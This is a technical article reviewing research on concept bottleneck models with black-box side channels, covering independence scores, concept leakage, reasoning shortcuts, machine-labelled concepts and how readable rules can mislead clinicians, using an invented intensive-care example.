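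Two of the models, the concept residual model and the concept embedding model, end in a neural network. The concept embedding model has two embeddings for each concept, mixes them according to the concept's score, and passes the mixtures to the final network. The linear residual model is a concept residual model that ends in a single linear layer instead. The other two models are DCR and CMR.

All five models scored low when trained only for accuracy, even the two neural models on the digit sums, where the final network could have learned addition from the concepts alone. A model may therefore use the black box even when the concepts are sufficient.

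With the penalty, the result on the digit sums depended on what each model could compute from the concepts alone.

| Model | Readable function | What it can express in bottleneck mode | Digit sums with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | No | Any pattern | Accurate and independent of the black box |
| Concept embedding model | No | Any pattern | Accurate and independent of the black box |
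| Linear residual model | Yes | Linear formulas | Accurate or independent, but not both |
| DCR | Yes | One fixed rule per class | Accurate or independent, but not both |
| CMR | Yes | As many rules as its list holds | Accurate or independent, but not both |

On the faces, builders could trade some accuracy for a higher score. The published curves show only the configurations that no other configuration beat on both measures, so a single trained model will probably fall somewhat below them.

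The linear residual model shows most clearly how little the penalty can reduce accuracy. On CelebA, its best accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed neurons without the penalty, but adding it shifted the largest weights to named concepts such as grey hair and sharply increased the concepts' share of the total weight. Weights alone would be weak evidence, because a neuron with large values can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. SIS avoids this problem because it depends only on the predictions.

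### Why a linear rule needs the black box on XOR

The linear model failed on the digit sums because no linear formula can express patterns like XOR. To express XOR, a formula that flags a case when $w_1c_1+w_2c_2+b>0$ would have to satisfy

$$w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad b\le 0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b\le 0.$$

Adding the two conditions on the left gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$. Adding the two on the right gives $w_1+w_2+2b\le 0$, so no weights can satisfy all four.

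With a black-box channel, one unnamed neuron can compute "first and not second", another can compute "second and not first", and the linear layer can add them. The model becomes fully accurate using only information in the concepts, but its SIS falls. The best linear formula gets three of the four combinations right, so if they are equally common, at least a quarter of the predictions must change in bottleneck mode, and SIS is at most 0.75.

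Digit sums contain the same pattern. For a sum of 9, the pairs (0, 9) and (1, 8) must count as "yes", while (0, 8) and (1, 9) must count as "no". A linear formula gives each digit in each position a fixed number of points, so the two "yes" pairs have the same total score as the two "no" pairs.

DCR has the same difficulty in bottleneck mode, where it must apply one fixed "and" rule to every case. CMR should do better because in bottleneck mode it joins all its rules with "or", which makes them an ordinary rule in DNF. In practice, it did not learn a list of rules that worked this way. Debot and Marra solved this by training decision trees on the true concepts, inserting the rules from the best tree into CMR, and letting it learn three more. This version was almost perfectly accurate and almost entirely independent of the black box.

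This is the most useful result in the paper for someone building with a LEN. A LEN can handle XOR without the black box, but only if it learns the pattern first. The tree result suggests that it is safer to fit the rules on the true concepts before adding the black box.

### Completeness scores

Other researchers measure whether the concepts contain enough information. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a completeness score as

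$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score is 1 when the input holds nothing relevant beyond the concepts and 0 when the concepts are irrelevant.

In the invented unit, 370 of 1,000 patients are at high risk, so there are 0.95 bits of uncertainty about a patient's class. Knowing the three concepts removes all uncertainty for the 300 patients the rule flags, but the other 700 still have a 10% chance of being high risk, which leaves an average of 0.33 bits across all patients. The concepts therefore remove 0.62 of the 0.95 bits, and if the X-ray removes the rest, the completeness score is 0.65. The rule is 93% accurate on the same patients, so the completeness score shouldn't be read as an accuracy.

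To estimate the score, Havasi and colleagues train a model whose black-box channel outputs a few unnamed yes/no variables $z$. They then train a small network $q(z\mid c)$ to guess these variables from the concepts alone:

$$C\approx\frac{H(y)+\mathbb E\big[\log \mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid c)}\,p(y\mid c,z)\big]}{H(y)+\mathbb E\big[\log \mathbb E_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\,p(y\mid c,z)\big]}.$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before anything is known. The numerator uses the guessed variables and the denominator uses the real ones. Users can also use the same small network to switch off the black-box channel when the concepts must fully explain a prediction. Havasi and colleagues recommend leaving the channel on when accuracy is the priority and a partial explanation is enough.

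They also propose using the score to see how much a model relies on the channel. Debot and Marra disagree, and their objection seems right. If the concepts suffice, the small network can reproduce $z$ from them, and the score is close to 1 however heavily the model uses $z$. The XOR model would get a perfect completeness score even though its linear layer adds only unnamed neurons. A builder can use a completeness score to decide whether to look for more concepts, but not to check whether the finished model uses the ones it has.

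### Correcting and scrambling the concepts

A common test of reliance is whether concept interventions raise accuracy. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) shows that this test can be badly misleading and adds two others. One replaces each case's concepts with those of a random other case. The other does the same with the black-box output (the residual), leaving the concepts unchanged.

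They used these tests to compare ways of disentangling the channels, which means training the black box not to repeat what the concepts already contain:

- Decorrelation penalises the covariance between each concept and each residual variable. The printed formula leaves out the pairs with matching positions, such as the third concept and the third residual variable, but a builder should penalise those as well.
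- Iterative normalisation rescales and rotates the combined outputs during training so that they become approximately uncorrelated.
- The mutual-information penalty reduces an estimated upper bound on the information that the two channels share, including non-linear patterns.

Covariance misses patterns like XOR. If two independent concepts are each present in half the cases, whether exactly one is present has zero covariance with either concept, even though the two together determine it.

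The table shows accuracy (%) in four conditions: normal use, true concepts, random concepts and random residual. The concepts for CIFAR-100 are 20 broad categories, each containing five of the 100 classes. The bird dataset has the cleaned labels, and the knee dataset is the set of arthritis X-rays.

| | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 11 / 20 / 1 / – | 75 / 99 / 2 / – | 69 / 96 / 39 / – |
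| Ordinary residual | 60 / 72 / 59 / 2 | 79 / 93 / 75 / 4 | 72 / 78 / 67 / 46 |
| Decorrelation | 60 / 73 / 59 / 2 | 79 / 94 / 61 / 16 | 72 / 82 / 56 / 57 |
| Iterative normalisation | 60 / 68 / 59 / 2 | 79 / 96 / 60 / 22 | 71 / 90 / 38 / 56 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60 / 83 / 8 / 11 | 76 / 96 / 19 / 44 | 67 / 94 / 40 / 66 |

With an ordinary residual, the black box can identify most of the birds almost without the concepts, which help mainly when its prediction is uncertain. The model is still 75% accurate when given the concepts of a random other bird, even though correcting the concepts raises accuracy from 79% to 93%.

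The birds with uncleaned labels are a worse case. A model with an ordinary residual scored 76% normally and 74% with random concepts, so it barely used the concepts. A model limited to the concepts scored only 37% when given the true annotations, close to the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues found for the best classifier on such annotations. Builders whose annotations describe individual pictures should expect results closer to these than to those on cleaned labels.

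The mutual-information penalty worked best but lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks in the table. On the knee task, the penalised model scored 67% and the model with no residual scored 69%, so a builder who got this result would do better to drop the black box.

Scrambling the residual is similar to cutting it off, but a random residual can push the prediction towards a wrong class, whereas bottleneck mode is meant to make the residual neutral. The 4% for the ordinary bird model therefore shows that the residual can override the concepts, but not how well the concepts would do without it.

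Even a perfectly disentangled black box could overturn any rule in the invented unit by using the X-ray sign, which is unrelated to the three concepts. Debot and Marra add that disentangling can do needless harm. If the concepts suffice and CMR's selector isn't allowed to use anything related to them, it chooses rules at random, even though the list might have worked well as a DNF rule.

### Dropping out the black-box channel

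CREAM limits the black box by randomly switching off its channel during training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends first training a classifier on the true concepts to see how complete they are, then choosing the lowest dropout rate that keeps concept channel importance above 0.5 and accuracy high. In the paper's experiments, a rate of about 0.8 was a good default, and a lower rate was enough when the concept set was complete.

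The threshold of 0.5 is too lenient for anyone who wants most predictions to be independent of the black box. On the clothing pictures with incomplete concepts, CREAM had an importance of 0.80, but its accuracy was 32 points above the maximum possible from the concepts alone. By the inequality above, its SIS can't exceed 0.68.

A simpler check in the paper shuffles one channel's values across the test cases and records how far accuracy falls. On the same clothing task, shuffling the black-box channel lowered accuracy by 35 points, and shuffling the concepts lowered it by 59. On every data set, this check required more dropout than the importance score did. When the clothing concepts were incomplete, they became the more important channel only at a dropout rate of about 0.75, compared with 0.3 when they were complete.

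Debot and Marra compared dropout with their own penalty, using the concept residual model on CelebA. Dropout raised SIS only as long as this did not reduce accuracy, and the penalty raised it further. This is because the dropout loss rewards correct predictions both with the channel on and with it off, but does not penalize differences between the two. If the X-ray lets the full model correct the rule, dropout training will allow this at any dropout rate below 1.

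They also tested a version in which the concept part learns from the labels alone and the black box learns to add to it. This resembles fitting the concept part first, as post-hoc models do, and it improved SIS only slightly. Freezing the rule keeps the black box from affecting its weights, but does not limit how many of the rule's answers the black box can overturn.

### Whether a readable model is enough

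All these controls assume that the black box is worth having. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should build readable models for such decisions, because explaining unreadable ones may perpetuate bad practices and cause serious harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021), a survey, adds that readable models do not generally lose accuracy, even on fixed data sets with fixed measures of success. It also argues that combining messy data with a complicated black box leads to worse decisions in practice, which test accuracy would not show.

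Rudin mainly criticizes black boxes with a separate explanation, such as a LEN that imitates the black box. Pairing a rule with a black box is different because the rule takes part in the prediction. If SIS is low, however, this difference is mostly formal, since the displayed rule often doesn't determine the answer.

The results on tabular data and knee X-rays support Rudin, since readable models there matched black boxes or came close.

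The evidence against the survey's claim comes mainly from tests with incomplete sets of concepts. On CIFAR-100 and the reduced set of animal concepts, models limited to the concepts scored about 18 and 24 points below black boxes, respectively. These results do not refute the claim, because it also covers interpretable neural networks for images, and a different readable model might have done better.

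*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from outside classification. It compared language models with and without a concept module across three orders of magnitude of computing power. The module's performance penalty was small and did not grow with scale, and in larger models more of each prediction went through concepts instead of the residual. Steerling-8B, a large language model with a concept module, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because it kept its residual, the result supports using a well-controlled pair more than it supports dropping the black box.

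Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the builder can still add the missing concept. If so, Rudin's advice is sound. If nobody can name the concept, the builder has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable decision.

### Choosing a point on the curve

Suppose the invented unit trains a pair at each of three penalty weights and compares each pair with the rule alone on 1,000 patients. "Corrected" counts the patients for whom the full model is right and bottleneck mode is wrong, and "spoiled" counts the reverse.

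| Model | Accuracy (%) | SIS | Accuracy in bottleneck mode (%) | Corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w=0$ | 98.0 | 0.71 | 71.0 | 280 / 10 |
| $w=0.1$ | 97.5 | 0.90 | 89.5 | 90 / 10 |
| $w=1$ | 97.0 | 0.94 | 93.0 | 50 / 10 |
| Rule alone | 93.0 | 1 | 93.0 | – |

Going from $w=0$ to $w=1$ adds 10 errors and makes 230 more predictions independent of the black box. This is a good trade because the rule could have done most of what the black box did at $w=0$. Going from $w=1$ to the rule alone adds 40 errors and makes only 60 more predictions independent. At $w=1$, the black box mainly supplies the missing X-ray sign, and losing nearly any of its corrections means missing a high-risk patient.

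A builder can find this bend in the curve as follows:

1. Check whether the concepts suffice. If they do, improve the rule and leave out the black box.
2. Train the best rule you can without a black box. Bottleneck mode is a poor substitute for this baseline, because the rule inside a pair may be badly trained, as at $w=0$.
3. Decide how many extra errors a readable decision is worth before looking at any results. Missed patients and false alarms may need different prices.
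4. Train the pair at several penalty weights and with several random seeds. On validation data, record the accuracy of both modes, SIS for each predicted class, and the corrected and spoiled cases.
5. Discard any model that another beats on both accuracy and SIS, then apply the price from step 3 to the rest. Include the rule alone as a candidate.
6. Show an expert the corrected cases. If the expert can name what they have in common, label it as a new concept and start again. Marcou and colleagues describe an automated relative of this step, incremental residual concept bottleneck models, which learn directions for the missing information and then try to match them with further human-interpretable concepts.
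7. Measure the chosen model once on fresh cases. If you report several models from the same 1,000 cases, widen the margins. For four models, a margin of 5.0 points covers all the scores together with 95% confidence.

The test is also useful after the model is deployed. Running the model with and without the black box for each new patient takes little extra computation, and the interface can mark every prediction that differs. For those patients, the doctor should see a notice that the rule does not account for the answer.

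## How a readable rule can still mislead

A high sidechannel independence score (SIS) shows that the black-box channel rarely changes the prediction, but the concepts in the rule may still not mean what their names suggest. Debot and Marra describe predictions based only on concepts as readable, but they assume that the builder has already prevented concept leakage and similar problems. If that assumption fails, a model with a perfect SIS can still give a doctor the wrong reason for a prediction.

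### Scores that carry more than their names

Suppose the invented intensive-care unit predicts "ventilated" from the chest X-ray. Ventilated patients score 0.9 if the X-ray also shows the sign that no concept covers, and 0.6 if it doesn't. Everyone else scores 0.1. Rounded at 0.5, the score is right about ventilation for every patient. The rule channel flags a patient if

$$10v+2o+2\ell>7.5,$$

where $v$ is the score for "ventilated", and $o$ and $\ell$ are 1 or 0 for "old" and "low blood pressure".

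| Patient | Score $v$ | Total | Prediction | Prediction with $v=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilated and old, no sign | 0.6 | 8 | High risk | High risk |
| Ventilated only, with the sign | 0.9 | 9 | High risk | High risk |
| Ventilated only, no sign | 0.6 | 6 | Low risk | High risk |

The formula distinguishes the last two patients even though they have the same three concept values. It therefore finds the 20 patients with the sign among the 200 who are ventilated only. The model has no black-box channel, so its SIS is 1. But the only reason available for flagging those 20 is "ventilated", which is also true of the 180 the model does not flag.

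In the last column, a nurse confirms that the patient is ventilated, and the interface sets the score to 1. The patient was ventilated all along, but the new score turns a correct prediction of low risk into a wrong one. If staff entered the true concept values for all 1,000 patients, accuracy would fall from 95% to 77%. A rule fitted to the true values would reach 93%.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the soft scores $\hat c$ add about the class once the yes/no values $c$ are known:

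$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c).$$

In the example, the score determines the class of 200 patients who each had a 10% chance of being at high risk. A 10% chance carries 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the leakage averages about 0.09 bits per patient across all 1,000.

Concept scores can leak extra information even if nobody trains them to predict the class. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept predictor separately, then froze it. Its two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the data contained no fours or fives. The true values were therefore always "no", so a classifier using them to tell odd digits from even ones could only guess, with 50% accuracy. With the predicted scores, it reached 69%. The "is a four" score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between fours and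 other digits, so it carries some information about the picture's shape.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, a class applied when at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had only two of them. The best possible accuracy from those two concepts alone is 75%, not about 83% as the paper states, because the missing concept decides the class in half the cases, where a model can only guess. The bottleneck model still exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing.

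The researchers then added an unnamed variable that could have carried the missing information. The two named scores still predicted the missing concept, at 0.68 and 0.69. Adding a black-box channel therefore doesn't by itself keep information about other concepts out of the concept scores.

### Testing for leakage

Concept accuracy is a poor test, as the ventilation score shows. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes. The models differed only in how much weight training put on the concept labels, and both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model kept its accuracy and the other fell 67 points short of what its final step could have achieved.

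A drop like this is strong evidence of leakage, but Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can leak without showing one. They therefore also score each concept directly, by comparing how much the predicted score and the true value reveal about the class:

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Across eight data sets, the correlation between the average of this score and the accuracy lost under correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The score can also help identify which concept leaks, which a fall in overall accuracy cannot. Putting more weight on the concept labels reduced leakage in the experiments but never removed it.

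Another test is to shuffle the concept labels so that they no longer match the pictures. A model that relies on its concepts should then do no better than chance. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model with rounded concepts passed this test on two sets of everyday photographs. A "label-free" model, which normally gets its concept labels from a vision-language model rather than people, stayed almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with real ones. Giving it the true concepts sharply lowered its accuracy.

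### Rounding the scores, and its limits

Rounding the concept scores before the final step removes the leak in the ventilation example, because 0.6 and 0.9 both become "yes". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the class. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores, but rounding lowered it to near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

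Rounding protects less well when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues made up meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible pictures and noting which side each picture fell on. They used these concepts to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with rounded values (%) | Accuracy with soft scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
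| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A hundred yes/no answers can nearly identify a picture even if none of them means anything. This is another reason to prefer short rules, since three rounded conditions can hide far less information than 80 can.

Rounding also removes the accuracy gained from the leak. In the invented unit, the 20 patients with the sign again can't be identified. To recover that accuracy, Havasi and colleagues added their side-channel to plain yes/no concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes how they also predicted the concepts one after another, so that each prediction could use the earlier ones. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that the side-channel makes the model harder to interpret and correct. But a builder can at least measure SIS for a separate channel, which isn't possible when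 the same information is hidden in "ventilated".

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. If the concepts lack some of the information a task requires, an accurate model has to get it another way. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies that missing information and keeps the information about each concept where a user can correct it.

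The main evidence comes from a test on bird photographs that used only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed variables identified the right species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model trained to avoid leakage. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. The leaky model also responded well to corrections, because its training included a loss much like the one Marcou and colleagues added.

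Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of them with the non-leaky one, about as many as two training runs of the non-leaky model shared with each other. Without the added loss, the overlap was only 2.0. But the comparison leaves out the smaller weights, and 500 of those can easily contribute more in total than the top five.

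The argument is convincing about accuracy, but it counts any side-channel as leakage. The bird model keeps the extra information in separate variables, so the argument defends pairing concepts with a black box. It doesn't justify accepting a "ventilated" score with information about an X-ray sign hidden in it. It also doesn't measure how many predictions depend on the unnamed variables. If removing them returned accuracy to around 48%, at least a quarter of the predictions would have to change.

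### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A leaking score still identifies its concept correctly once rounded, but a score can also stand for a different concept. Marra and colleagues give the example of a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. It can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, because the car stops either way. The mistake does no harm until someone reuses the concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people.

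The same thing could happen in the invented unit if nobody labels the concepts. In "ventilated and (old or low blood pressure)", the last two concepts play the same role, so a network could merge them into one score. If the builder named that score "old", the rule would read "ventilated and old". The network would flag exactly the right 300 patients, and the rule would match it perfectly, but some of the patients counted as old would be 30-year-olds with low blood pressure.

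Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. In their main task, a model had to decide whether the sum of two pictured digits was odd. The model is meant to recognise both digits and add them. It can instead treat every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and still give the same answers. Far more shortcuts are possible if the model has to learn the rule as well as the concepts. With only the digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 for a fixed rule and about 100,000 for a learned one.

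The models took these shortcuts in practice. Six methods trained without concept labels reached F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.99 for the answer, but only 0.07 to 0.49 for the digits. When the task was to predict the sum itself, which allows no shortcuts, most of the methods recognised the digits well.

To test unfamiliar cases, the researchers trained a concept bottleneck model without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. A model can solve the remaining pairs by coding even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second code from the first. This gives 1 for "odd, even" and 0 for two even or two odd digits, but it gives −1 for "even, odd", so the model fails on those pairs. The table shows the F1 score for the answer.

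| Supervision besides the answers | Familiar pairs | "Even, odd" pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule also trained on the true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digits labelled | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Labelling the concepts was not enough, because the rule had still learned from a biased set of combinations. Even with both kinds of supervision, the rule scored only 0.69 on the unfamiliar pairs when the researchers gave it the true digits directly. Several popular remedies that need no labels improved neither the concepts nor the rule. One of them did keep the model from merging different digits, though. This was contrastive learning, which trains a model to treat altered versions of a picture alike.

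A LEN on top of a predictor with fully labelled concepts is much less likely to mislead than most of these models. Its builder should still check the concept scores on rare combinations, such as young, ventilated patients with low blood pressure. Overall concept accuracy can hide a mistake that affects only a few patients.

### Concept labels from a vision-language model

Labelling every concept by hand is expensive, so many builders use a vision-language model, trained on pictures and text together, to label the concepts in each picture. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human annotations, using the same list of concepts for both.

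The quality of the labels depended heavily on the task. On bird photographs, the best labeller, Grounding DINO, had 97% precision and 90% recall, so few of its labels were wrong and it found most of the concepts present. On photographs of celebrities, the best labeller had 69% precision and 67% recall. On computer-generated pictures of 3D objects, the best precision was 32%, with 30% recall, although the concepts were simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that artificial pictures like these differed too much from the labellers' training data.

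They then trained bottleneck models on the labels. Each cell gives the F1 score for the class, a concept quality score and a leakage score. The leakage score, where lower is better, measures how well the concepts least related to the class can predict it, compared with how well their true values can.

| Source of concept labels | 3D objects | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
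| CLIP (label-free model) | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

On the celebrity data, both models trained with machine labels predicted the class better than the one trained with human labels, although their concepts were much worse. Anyone who judged the models only by final accuracy would have chosen the wrong one. The paper describes the concept-quality score as an area under the ROC curve, but by that measure the lowest values, around 0.24, would be far worse than guessing. It therefore seems safer to use these scores only to compare the models with each other.

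The labellers in this study were small by current standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Better labels wouldn't prevent leakage, though, since the models with human labels leaked too. Debole and colleagues suggest taking the labeller's confidence into account during training and asking people to annotate the concepts it handles badly. To find those concepts, a builder needs some human labels for every concept on the hospital's own images, because a labeller's accuracy on birds doesn't predict its accuracy on X-rays.

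### When corrections stop helping

If a model gets concepts wrong on a noisy X-ray, an expert who can still read the image can correct them. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that these corrections help much less if the model also has a black-box channel. Correcting a concept doesn't change that channel, and on an unfamiliar image the channel's output may be unlike anything the final step was trained on. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

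Researchers added random black and white specks to test pictures, then replaced all the models' predicted concepts with their true values. An ordinary bottleneck model was then as accurate on noisy pictures as on clean ones, because its final step received the same values in both cases. A concept embedding model, which can pass extra information through its embeddings, remained much less accurate on the noisy pictures.

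Suppose an old, ventilated patient in the invented unit has a blurred X-ray from a portable machine. The nurse confirms all three concepts, and the rule channel contributes +2.0. If the blur makes the black box contribute −3.1, the total is −1.1 and the patient counts as low risk. A high SIS measured on clear X-rays doesn't rule this out, because the black box may have far more influence on blurred ones.

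The researchers' own model, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when it is unsure about a concept. It represents each concept by a fixed embedding $\bar c$ plus a part $r(x)$ that depends on the picture:

$$c=\bar c+\big(1-H(\hat p)\big)\,r(x),$$

where $H(\hat p)$ is the uncertainty of the concept's predicted probability, measured in bits. At a probability of 0.98, about 86% of the extra part gets through, and at 0.6 only 3% does. During training, the model also has to classify using the fixed embeddings alone, and it randomly drops the extra parts.

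MixCEM beat the concept embedding model by up to about 48% on a set of animal photographs with few concepts, when concepts were corrected on noisy pictures. But noise still greatly reduced its accuracy on the birds with a reduced set of concepts. Both models were about 74% accurate there on clean pictures. With specks on 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM fell to 30% and the concept embedding model to 24%.

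A builder could scale an added black-box score in the same way. With the score for "ventilated" at 0.6, the −3.1 would shrink to about −0.1, and the patient would stay at high risk. But the black box could then no longer find the X-ray sign in blurred pictures. The method also relies on the model's scores reflecting its uncertainty, so it offers little protection if an unfamiliar picture produces a confident score. And it can't help if the picture is so poor that the expert can't judge the concepts either.

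Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose a minimum standard that is easy to adopt. After an expert corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only those concepts. In the invented unit, the model should be at least 93% accurate once all three concepts are correct. A hospital could check this on a few hundred patients whenever it changes its X-ray equipment.

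### What a reader can do with the rule

None of these failures makes the rule look wrong. "Ventilated and old" is a plausible reason for high risk even when "old" means "old or has low blood pressure". To catch the error, the reader has to notice that the patient is 30, and a rule that is hard to follow leaves less time and attention for that.

The two 2021 papers on LENs measure readability by the number of terms in a rule, which is a rough measure. In the invented unit, the DNF rule for high risk is "(ventilated and old) or (ventilated and low blood pressure)", which has four terms. The DNF rule for everyone else is "not ventilated, or (not old and not low blood pressure)", which has three. The second rule therefore counts as easier to read, although it contains three negations and many readers would probably find it harder.

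The count also doesn't reflect that a "no" can be harder to check than a "yes". A doctor can confirm a "yes" from a rule in DNF by finding one alternative that holds, but confirming a "no" means finding a failed condition in every alternative. With 20 alternatives of three conditions each, a "yes" takes three checks if the interface points to the right alternative, while a "no" can take 20 or more. In a hospital, a wrong "no" may well be more dangerous than a wrong "yes".

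The 30 volunteers who chose concepts to delete from post-hoc bottleneck models improved the models' accuracy, so people can find concepts that don't belong. But those volunteers worked with weighted concepts, not logical rules, and their task was to look for faults, which a doctor on a busy ward isn't doing. The security expert who reviewed malware clauses judged whether they were plausible, and a misleading rule can be plausible.

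Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people were reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability. This is evidence about what people want from a model, not how well they understand a rule. Debot and Marra write that what counts as a readable function is "subjective to the human user", so a builder should test rules on the people who will use them.

Such a test can be fairly small. The builder could show doctors real cases with the model's prediction and rule, and plant errors like those above in some of them, such as a young patient whom the rule calls old. Different groups would see rules with two or eight alternatives, with or without negations, and another group would see only the prediction. The builder would record how long each decision takes and how many errors the doctors catch. Detecting a difference between 80% and 60% of errors caught, with 80% power at the usual 5%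 significance level, takes about 80 independent judgments of planted errors per group. If doctors who see the rule catch no more errors than those who see only the prediction, the rule isn't helping them oversee the model, even if it is short.
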